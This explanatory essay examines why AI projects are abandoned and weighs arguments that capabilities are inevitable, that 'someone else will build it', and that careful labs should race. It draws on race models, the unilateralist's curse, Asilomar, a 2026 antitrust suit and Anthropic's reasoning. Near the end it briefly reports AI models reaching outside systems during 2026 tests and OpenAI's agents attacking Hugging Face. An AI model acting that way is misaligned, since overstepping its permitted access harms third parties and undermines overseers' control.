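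The researchers collected reasons for dropping AI systems from academic papers, journalism, industry reports and civil society material, and sorted them into six categories. They then looked for these reasons in two sets of real cases, one from a public incident database and the other from a survey of practitioners. The table gives the number of survey cases in each category. A case can belong to several categories.

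| Category | Examples | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, privacy, misuse, job losses | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from staff, users, experts or campaigners | 8 |
| Development lifecycle challenges | Poor data, weak performance, no way to measure the thing of interest | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, too little support from leaders | 9 |
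| Resource constraints | Cost, missing expertise, scarce computing power | 9 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability, copyright | 1 |

The incident database, AIAAIC, relies on public contributions and had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the entries for responses such as "suspension" or "scrapped", read the 143 that matched, and kept the 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. In 77 of these cases, the organisation had already deployed the system. Ethical concerns, most often about bias or privacy, contributed in 81 cases, and resource constraints in only 4.

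In the survey, by contrast, only one of the 12 abandoned systems had reached deployment, and six ended while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data. One of these projects was meant to identify high-risk labour operations at sea, but the team had trouble finding reliable records of which vessels had offended. The researchers recruited practitioners through professional networks and kept 28 complete responses. These described the 12 abandoned systems and 5 others that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but did not, which make up the 17 cases in the table.

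Much of this contrast comes from how each set of cases was compiled. A system usually enters an incident database because it has harmed or alarmed people and someone has written about it, which favours deployed systems with ethical problems. A company that quietly cancels a prototype because the data are poor does not make the news, and reporters can rarely see budgets or disagreements between managers.

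The effect can be large, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose organisations drop 900 projects before deployment, 90 of them partly for ethical reasons, and 100 systems after deployment, 80 of them partly for ethical reasons. Ethical concerns then played a part in 170 of 1,000 cases, or 17 per cent. In a database that recorded only the 100 deployed systems, the figure would be 80 per cent.

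The survey's twenty-eight volunteers cannot represent the industry, and they may have preferred to tell a researcher that a project had technical faults than that it was unethical. Practitioners in the survey chose their own reasons, while a researcher drew the reasons for the incidents from public accounts. The stated reason can depend on who is speaking. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, worried about misinformation, but when the university took the model down, its spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

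Neither set of cases includes ideas that nobody proposed. If an engineer decides not to suggest a system for rating citizens because of a published principle, there is no cancelled project to report. Principles could therefore have more influence than these figures show, though that influence would be hard to measure.

Still, the survey's details don't suggest that ethical objections often decide the matter alone. In all three cases with ethical concerns, the respondent also reported development problems. Respondents wanted to stop five projects but could not, and none of those involved an ethical concern. In one of the five, a practitioner warned that a system for extracting lease details might make them up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

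In the 81 incidents with ethical concerns, people objected, often in public and after the system was in use. These incidents are not evidence that principles work, either, because they do not show that anyone inside the organisation consulted a statement of principles.

Most of the practitioners reported no specific individual, team or organisational procedure for deciding whether to build, and one said that the organisation needed a central AI strategy. Published toolkits for responsible AI would not have helped them much. Chappidi and Singh quote an earlier finding that most of these toolkits assume the decision to develop a system "has already been made". Greene, Hoffmann and Stark found the same assumption in statements of principles.

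The lack of this process can lead to wasted work. Two of the survey teams had trouble establishing the correct answers to judge their models against, but stopped only after they had begun training or evaluating them. A short review at the start, with authority to reject the project, might have saved both teams that work. It would also have given people a set time to raise ethical objections, before the organisation had spent money it would be reluctant to write off.

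Chappidi and Singh suggest that people who want to stop a harmful system should also use the other reasons, for example by pointing out what a lawsuit or a privacy investigation would cost. This may well work better than citing a principle, but the result may not last. An organisation that gives up a system only because of its cost has no reason to refuse it once the cost falls. Several respondents expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects when they had more time or staff, and three had found it cheaper or easier to get a similar system from outside. Some systems in the incident database also came back. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued operating them in Pittsburgh.

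## The step from "can be built" to "should be built"

When an organisation drops an AI system and later returns to it, the reversal seems to confirm the common belief that whatever people can build, someone will build. This inevitability claim is about facts, so history can count for or against it. The feasibility claim, that people should build something because they can, is a moral claim that no historical record could prove.

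A person's view on whether a product will be made can differ from their view on whether it should be. Someone may be sure that criminals will always sell fake medicines and still think that nobody should. Someone else may think that a drug for a rare disease should exist but expect no company to make it because too few patients could pay.

### Where the two claims came from

Moral philosophers commonly accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan reversed the phrase in 1967, when he subtitled *The Triumph of Technology* "'Can' Implies 'Ought'". He was describing an attitude he wanted planners to give up. He thought they should decide what they want, and why, before assessing what is feasible.

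Suppose a railway company learns that cameras can now identify every passenger. If it believes that "can" implies "ought", it will buy the cameras and then look for a use. Ozbekhan would have it first decide what it wants, such as fewer assaults on platforms, and then compare the cameras with more staff or better lighting.

People often credit Dennis Gabor, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing holography, with a "law" that whatever can be made will be made, but this fits poorly with his best-known passage on the subject. In his book *Inventing the Future* (1963), he wrote that "the future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented" (quoted in TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it*). In the same passage, quoted at greater length in *Invent the Future* (2019), he also called people "the masters of our fate".

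The French sociologist Jacques Ellul came much closer to the inevitability claim. In *The Technological Society*, he used "technique" to mean both machines and every standardised procedure for finding "the one best method" of getting a result. He argued that once people judge everything by efficiency, the most efficient method wins and no outside purpose steers the process any longer. Ellul deplored this, so he held something like the inevitability claim but rejected the feasibility claim. Critics have called him a fatalist. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, partly excuses his gloom by noting that he wrote in the early 1950s, soon after a world war and at the start of the nuclear arms race. His theory also does not easily explain how environmental campaigners later won restrictions on efficient but harmful products.

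The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, conflated the two claims. At a security hearing in 1954, he explained why he had stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb once a better design appeared. When people see something "technically sweet", he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. This may be an accurate description of physicists, but it also sounds like an excuse. A listener may conclude that the physicists were right to go ahead, when Oppenheimer had said only that they usually do.

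The word "must" makes it easy to slide from "can be built" to "should be built", because "We must build it" can be a prediction or an instruction. Someone who has argued only for the prediction can carry on as if the audience had accepted the instruction.

### The missing premise

Written out, the feasibility claim is a very short argument:

1. People can build this capability.
2. Therefore they should build it.

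The conclusion does not follow, because the premise contains nothing about what is good or right. People can also leave the capability unbuilt. If "can" were enough to produce "ought", they would have a duty to build it and a duty not to. The argument needs something that favours building:

1. People can build this capability.
2. New power or knowledge is always good, and good enough to outweigh any reason against getting it.
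3. Therefore they should build the capability.

This version is valid, but hardly anyone would accept the added premise after thinking about it. A new bacterial weapon gives people a new power, but its only function is to make other people sick. The premise can also be impossible to follow. It would require a team to build both a voice cloner and a detector of cloned voices in the same year, even if the team only had time for one.

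Oppenheimer stated a premise of this kind openly in 1945, when he told his former colleagues that their work had been an "organic necessity" and that it was good to give mankind "the greatest possible power to control the world". *Organic Necessity*, an essay in the philosophy of technology, rejects the division of labour this implies, in which scientists supply the power and everyone else works out how to live with it. It argues that scientists are part of "us" and that values other than knowledge should also guide research.

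In 1990 the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto concluded that "can implies ought" is invalid as a principle. He was arguing against both determinists, who think technology develops by its own laws, and voluntarists, who think people can steer it however they like. He agreed with the determinists that technology influences what people value and do, so that it can seem to issue commands, but he argued that every such command depends on a value. For example, "You must build a voice cloner that works from a short recording" applies to a hospital that wants to give patients their voices back and has only short recordings. It doesn't apply to anyone who lacks that aim or who thinks the harm from fraud would be too great.

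Some commands still hold under his argument, because some values are very hard to reject. Hofmann (2006), in *When means become ends*, gives the example of a dying child whom doctors could save with an available respirator. The doctors have no real choice but to use it. But their duty comes from the child's need, and would disappear if the respirator did nothing for the child.

### What happens when people believe they have no choice

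Hofmann, a Norwegian medical ethicist, was more interested in the effects of believing in a "technological imperative". People are responsible only for what they can influence, so if developers, buyers and officials all believe that a technology is coming whatever they do, they feel no responsibility for it and do not assess it. The technology then spreads, which seems to confirm that nobody could have stopped it.

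Hofmann's main case is a Norwegian debate about ultrasound scans in early pregnancy. Opponents of routine screening warned that it would lead to selective abortion for sex or for minor defects, and that nobody could restrict the scans once hospitals had introduced them. Hofmann asked how people who are free to decide whether to introduce a machine could lose that freedom by introducing it. He found nothing in the technology that would prevent them from deciding later not to use it.

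He conceded that hospitals in many countries had come to use ultrasound for purposes that nobody had discussed beforehand. One reason he gave was that people accept a test because they fear they would regret refusing it. The opponents were therefore reasonable to think that uses tend to spread, even if they were wrong that this must happen. A hospital board that expects uses to spread has good reason to set limits before it buys the machine.

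Hofmann's argument also has a gap. It shows that "we", meaning everyone who develops, sells and uses a technology, could decide otherwise, but not that any one of those people could. An engineer may correctly believe that the project will go ahead regardless, and whether that is a reason to join in is a separate question about replaceability.

*Technology* (1990), a paper on the responsibility of scientists and engineers, criticises the view that technology is neutral and that only its users make moral choices. Inventors can use this view to excuse themselves from blame, just as they can use the opposite belief that technology runs itself.

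### A presumption in favour of inventing

A defender of building can give up the claim that new power is always good and argue instead that people may seek knowledge and build what they like unless someone gives a good enough reason to stop them. This principle is far more plausible, because it leaves people free to explore and invent without asking permission, and because nobody can list the uses of a discovery in advance.

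Following Ozbekhan's order of work strictly would have prevented some good inventions. Hofmann mentions three medical technologies that had no clear application at first: nuclear magnetic resonance, impedance analysis and optical spectral analysis. Companies and researchers spent millions looking for uses for them. Only nuclear magnetic resonance became a success, in the MRI scanner, but a planner who insisted on a purpose from the start might have rejected all three.

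Several things could defeat the presumption, most obviously serious harm to people who have not agreed to the risk. Another is a wrong done in developing the capability, such as training a voice cloner on recordings taken without consent. A harder case is a technology that destroys the conditions people need to run their own lives. Liberals usually let the state interfere with a technology only if it directly harms someone. *Technology, Ecology, Autonomy, and the State* examines whether the state may also act in this harder case, using the example of ecological change affecting the Inuit in Canada. Voice cloning may have a milder effect of the same sort. If nobody can trust a familiar voice on the telephone, even people whom no fraudster ever calls have lost something.

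The presumption is strongest for research, since knowledge can be valuable in itself and a laboratory result harms few people. It is much weaker for a company's decision to publish a model's weights, because other people bear the risk. Since research and development overlap so much in machine learning, a developer can stretch the freedom to inquire to cover building.

Even if nobody rebuts the presumption in favor of building, it supports only the claim that a company may build. A company that relies on it can say that nobody has shown why it should stop. To say that it *ought* to build, the company would need a separate argument showing that people need the benefits.

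### What the technological completion conjecture predicts

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the most careful version of the inevitability claim. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where the sand is poured determines where the piles rise first, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues long enough.

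He says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would produce it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. He thinks the second is unlikely in the long run, because progress elsewhere may make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

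The conjecture is too weak to support most claims that a product is inevitable. It covers broad capabilities, so it does not imply that anyone will build a particular system, and it gives no date by which a capability will arrive. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability does not mean people will use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Even if cheap voice cloning was bound to come eventually, it still matters whether it came before or after banks stopped accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

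The conjecture is also almost impossible to refute because it sets no deadline. If people have gone 50 years without building a technology they could build, a believer can still say they will build it later. We can use history to test only a stronger claim, that people build valuable things soon after they become able to.

### Technologies that people left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that this stronger claim is false. She listed technologies that she guessed were valuable and that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, human cloning and some vaccine research. Progress can also be slow when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing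 about 300,000 Americans a year.

A list of guesses is weak evidence, so her colleagues examined some cases in detail. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which a technology was feasible and people could have expected to gain a lot from it, but held back because it would have harmed others. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three candidates.

The first was solar geoengineering, in which aircraft would spread particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single large country might gain about $10 billion a year. Scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen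 broke the taboo. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither had gone ahead by March 2023.

This is good evidence that scientists can hold back a line of research for decades, but weaker evidence that governments refused a tempting technology. It was more a delay than a refusal. Nobody had shown outdoors that the method was safe and effective, partly because opponents had blocked the experiments, so its feasibility was still in doubt. The worst harms of warming also lie in the future, so a government that waits may not need the method yet.

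Countries have run nuclear reactors since the 1950s, yet Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Limits on deployment also slowed development, because engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. The benefits were real but spread across the public, since much of the gain from replacing coal is better health, which a plant's owner cannot charge for. Still, some countries clearly refused a technology they could have had. France meanwhile built many reactors, so the case doesn't show that every country would refuse.

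The remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine quickly. Researchers knew how to run these trials, having run at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. A challenge trial might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using them lost trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives. But it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from an earlier vaccine. The ethics boards that approve trials also had reason to be cautious, because people blame them for trials that go wrong but rarely for trials that never happen. The whole value of a challenge trial of a covid vaccine lay in speed, so delaying it had the same effect as refusing it. The first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

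AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason to doubt its three cases is the question of who could have captured the gains, and that seems right. The project also looked for examples of restraint, so the three cases cannot show how common restraint is.

Whether such cases refute the inevitability claim depends on whether it means that someone will build the capability at least once or that the practice will become widespread. Grace notes that scientists in many countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even without an explicit agreement between those countries. One scientist in China did edit the genes of babies, and went to prison for it. His work confirms the first version of the claim, but the practice had not become widespread when Grace wrote. Joy cites biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment, but they are a worse example of restraint because the Soviet Union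 went on developing them in secret.

Delaying a dangerous capability can be worthwhile even if the delay eventually ends. Grace criticises the habit of treating a temporary pause as no pause at all. A delay of thirty years would give people time to prepare for the capability.

AI may be harder to hold back than these technologies. AI Impacts points out that a nuclear plant is recognisable early in construction, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. Companies can also turn more of AI's benefits into profit than the builder of a power plant can with the benefits of cleaner air.

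### Institutions and the pace of AI's effects

A capability can arrive long before it changes much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They call the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles technological determinism. They say many heads of AI companies express this belief, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities down.

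If they are right, people still have many decisions to make about a capability that was bound to exist, including who adopts it, for what, and under which rules. This is no argument for refusing to build. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and they would rather make drug testing faster than use its slowness as a brake. *Preparing for Launch*, from IFP, a think tank that wants faster scientific progress, similarly criticises slow drug approvals and conservation groups that block clean energy projects.

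These examples are all benefits, which limits how reassuring the argument is. A hospital needs trials, training and a budget before it can use a new AI tool, but a fraudster can use a voice cloner with only a telephone. The AI models that reached outside systems during tests in 2026 did so before any customer had adopted them. Slow institutions delay such harms much less than they delay cures, so the decision whether to build matters more for these harms.

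## The argument that someone else will build it

An engineer may think that nobody should build a certain capability, expect that somebody will, and conclude that refusing to help is pointless. This is the replaceability argument. Written out, it runs:

1. Other developers are able to build this capability.
2. If I refuse, one of them will build it.
3. So my refusal would not prevent any harm.
4. I would build it more carefully than they would.
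5. So I may build it, and perhaps I should.

Premise 4 turns the argument from a mere excuse for taking part into a reason to build the capability first, often put as "better us than them".

Premise 2 is more specific than the inevitability claim, which leaves open who will build the capability and when. A refusal changes nothing only if a rival builds much the same thing at about the same time. If the rival would need two more years, refusing delays the capability by two years. If nine firms already sell voice cloning, a tenth gives fraudsters one more supplier and probably lowers the price a little. When people say that refusing would make no difference, the difference would often be small or hard to see.

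### George and the weapons laboratory

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams devised a case in which the argument's premises are true. George, a chemist with poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

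If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt that this was the right answer, and he explained their doubt in terms of integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. If he must set it aside whenever another person's plans mean that doing so would have better consequences, he has no commitments of his own. Williams also rejected the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On his view, George would be less responsible for a worse weapon made by the keener chemist than for one he made himself.

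A separate objection is that George would be complicit. If he takes the job and does it competently, he has helped to make weapons, and anyone they injure can count him among the people responsible. He is still responsible if someone else would have taken the job, just as a getaway driver is still guilty if the gang had another driver waiting.

Neither objection settles the matter. The people an army might use the weapons against have good reason to prefer a reluctant George to his rival, and they may think their lives matter more than his clear conscience. Integrity is also a weaker reason for a company to refuse than for a person, although a company's employees have convictions too.

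The case shows that the consequences can favour taking part while other moral reasons count against it. It can't show how often the consequences favour taking part, because Williams fixed the facts. A real chemist would have to guess whether the zealous rival exists, and the person telling him about the rival is trying to recruit him. He would also have to guess whether he could work slowly without losing the job, and whether he would still object to the weapons after ten years in the laboratory. Engineers who consider joining a military AI project have to make the same guesses.

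### The bandits and the beans

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" gives an example of people who each add a little to a large harm. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Some of the bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

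Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole. In each of the two raids, every bandit takes a hundred beans and is responsible for one lunch's worth of hunger. Even without appealing to integrity, one can see that the bandits are wrong about the consequences, because each of them counts a hundred small harms as zero.

The bean example does not refute the argument that George's colleague made, because George's refusal leaves the laboratory fully staffed, while a bandit who stays at home leaves one more bean in every bowl. The cases would be alike only if a reserve bandit stepped in whenever somebody dropped out. But many people who say "someone else will build it" are in the bandits' position. A researcher who joins a laboratory of several thousand may bring a dangerous system forward by a day. If it matters when a thousand researchers each do this,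 it also matters when one does.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a small mathematical model to examine what rivalry does to caution. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, between 0 and some maximum, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

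score = *c* − *s*.

The team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, so the losers' precautions do not reduce the risk. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's safe victory depends on the hostility between the teams, called "enmity" in the model. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy for a rival to win safely, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

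Suppose enmity is 1 and every team knows every other team's capability. The team in second place can win only by being less careful than the leader, so it drops all its precautions. The leader then stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in capability. If its capability is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.6, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Adding teams increases the risk, because the gap between the top two tends to shrink.

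Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but it might have won anyway, and then it has added danger without gaining anything. That possibility makes every team somewhat more careful. The table shows the chance of disaster under these rules when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and the maximum. A higher maximum makes skill matter more in the race and risk-taking matter less.

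| Teams | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 45% |

These results are a problem for the "better us than them" argument. A careful developer that enters the race adds another team to it. If it takes full precautions whatever the others do, it wins only when its lead is large enough to make up for the time they take. Otherwise, its precautions have no effect.

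The percentages depend on restrictive assumptions, so they are not forecasts. In the model, teams choose a safety level once and can't revise it, one team wins everything, and nobody can make a binding agreement. Precautions always slow a team down, although in practice a company whose AI systems misbehave may also lose time and customers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also gives every team the same payoff in a disaster.

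*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the threat of a shared disaster, however large, does not make rivals slow down. The reasoning resembles the replaceability argument. If a rival is going to deploy anyway, I suffer the disaster whether or not I deploy, so only the prize for coming first affects my decision.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a country's or company's own interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. The paper argues that racers overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, people help make premise 2 true by acting on it, because a rival who would have gone slowly speeds up on hearing that someone else has started.

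### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project can go ahead even without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each follows only their own judgement, the group will act more often than it should, because one person who is too optimistic is enough for the action to be taken.

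Suppose a project is harmful, and each of *N* developers independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it worth building. The chance that all of them get it right is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one builds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten developers each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to build a harmful project, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With fifty developers it is about 92 per cent. A good project is much less likely to be lost through error, because if each of the ten has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, it goes unbuilt only if all ten reject it.

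The same figures can be used to test premise 2. For any one of the ten developers, the chance that at least one of the other nine builds the harmful project is about 37 per cent, so refusing has about a 63 per cent chance of preventing the harm. A developer who says "someone will do it anyway" is more likely wrong than right here, and if all ten act on that belief, the project is certain to go ahead.

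The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently. But developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they may well be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance would fall back to 5 per cent.

Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations, and described three ways to follow it. Developers can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. They can adjust their own judgement to allow for the unilateralist's curse. Or they can defer to what the group would decide, for example by a vote, even if they think the group is mistaken.

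Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared the problem to the "winner's curse" at auctions, in which the highest bidder has often paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder adjusts for this by bidding below their own estimate. Likewise, a developer who finds that nine competent rivals have looked at a project and declined should suspect that they noticed something the developer missed.

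This makes the curse less general than people sometimes suppose. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that it does not affect all agents, since those who know they are fallible can act more cautiously. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting without society's consent. A whistleblower who publishes what colleagues would rather hide is one example, and a strict principle of conformity would have silenced many whistleblowers. The principle seems most reasonable where the harm would be large and irreversible and would fall on people outside the group, as when someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

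### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

If a harmful project goes ahead because each developer expects the others to build it, the obvious solution is for them all to agree not to. Biologists did something like this in the 1970s, soon after learning to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to strains that live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

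In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or add DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work under conditions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. Those at the meeting also agreed that the most dangerous experiments should not be done. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

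The moratorium disproves the idea that competitors never hold back. These scientists were competing for discoveries and prizes, and any of them could have used the pause to get ahead. But it was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment, so each laboratory gave up little, and it ended with permission to build. It mainly gave people time to design safeguards before most of the experiments took place.

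Several conditions that helped the biologists are missing in AI. A few public agencies paid for most of the research in 1975, and a scientist who ignored them risked losing the money, whereas the largest AI developers rely on private investors. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The biotechnology industry hardly existed in 1975, and the organisers kept the military uses of the technique off the agenda, so companies and militaries, the two groups with the strongest reasons to break an agreement, were mostly absent. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme later used genetic engineering.

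Legal risk can also now discourage restraint rather than encourage it. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they might be liable if somebody caught a disease from their organisms, which made strict rules more attractive. AI companies may be sued for agreeing to slow down.

### The antitrust suit over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the subscribers' claim that the companies had agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that subscribers would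 get less for their money.

The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. But the replaceability argument makes slowing down alone look futile. The complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The plaintiffs treat this statement as early evidence of a conspiracy, but it is also a fair description of the problem in the race model.

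Their concern is still reasonable, because companies that agree to hold back a product can keep prices up and newcomers out, and safety is a convenient reason to give. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case to argue that courts and agencies should not weigh harm to competition against other benefits.

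Most of the experts the business group asked opposed an antitrust exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance from the government. For example, a company can ask the Department of Justice for a letter saying whether the department would challenge a particular plan. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

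Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but OpenAI's Sam Altman said there was no need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption.

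A law that limits every developer would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a private agreement. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation. Until such a law exists, the antitrust risk gives each company another reason, or excuse, to say it can't stop alone.

### Anthropic and "better us than them"

Anthropic makes frontier models and has said since its founding that such models could be extremely dangerous. Amodei's reasons for building them anyway are the most developed version of "better us than them". In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called humanity's passage to very powerful AI "inevitable". In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must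 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that a careful company could make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. Amodei argues that other companies would copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff and customers who care about safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises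 to pause unilaterally, and to its presenting AI that improves AI to investors as an advantage.

A company can build a technology it sincerely believes is dangerous without being inconsistent, if it also believes that others will build it, and less carefully. The signatures do not establish whether those beliefs are true. The signatories include people who want a halt to AI development and people who want it to go as fast as possible. According to Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, they share a fear of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

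Anthropic's case for premise 2 is good in one respect, since OpenAI and Google would plainly be building frontier models without it. But George was offered a job that somebody was going to take, whereas Anthropic's founders added a competitor by creating a new laboratory. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so the company's existence has probably brought dangerous capabilities forward, by an amount nobody has measured. He also writes that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. By his own reckoning, then, lost time matters a great deal, although he thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to learn from.

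The evidence on whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals is mixed. Anthropic came slightly behind OpenAI when Wang and colleagues checked how well companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

The "Race to the Top" contradicts the race model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down. If precautions also attract good researchers, a careful team can win, and its rivals have to become more careful to keep up. Amodei's evidence is that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is plausible, but it is the company's own account, and it doesn't show that the other companies adopted the practice. Outside scrutiny may be a better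 example. Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators the access employees have, and later that month six companies accepted outside auditors under the White House accord. The attack on Hugging Face could explain the accord just as well.

The hardest premise to check is that Anthropic would build more carefully than the others, because every laboratory can say this about itself and each has a large financial stake in the answer. The winner's curse applies here too, since the founders most likely to start a laboratory for this reason are those who most overrate their own caution. Embedded evaluators would help if they could publish what they find.

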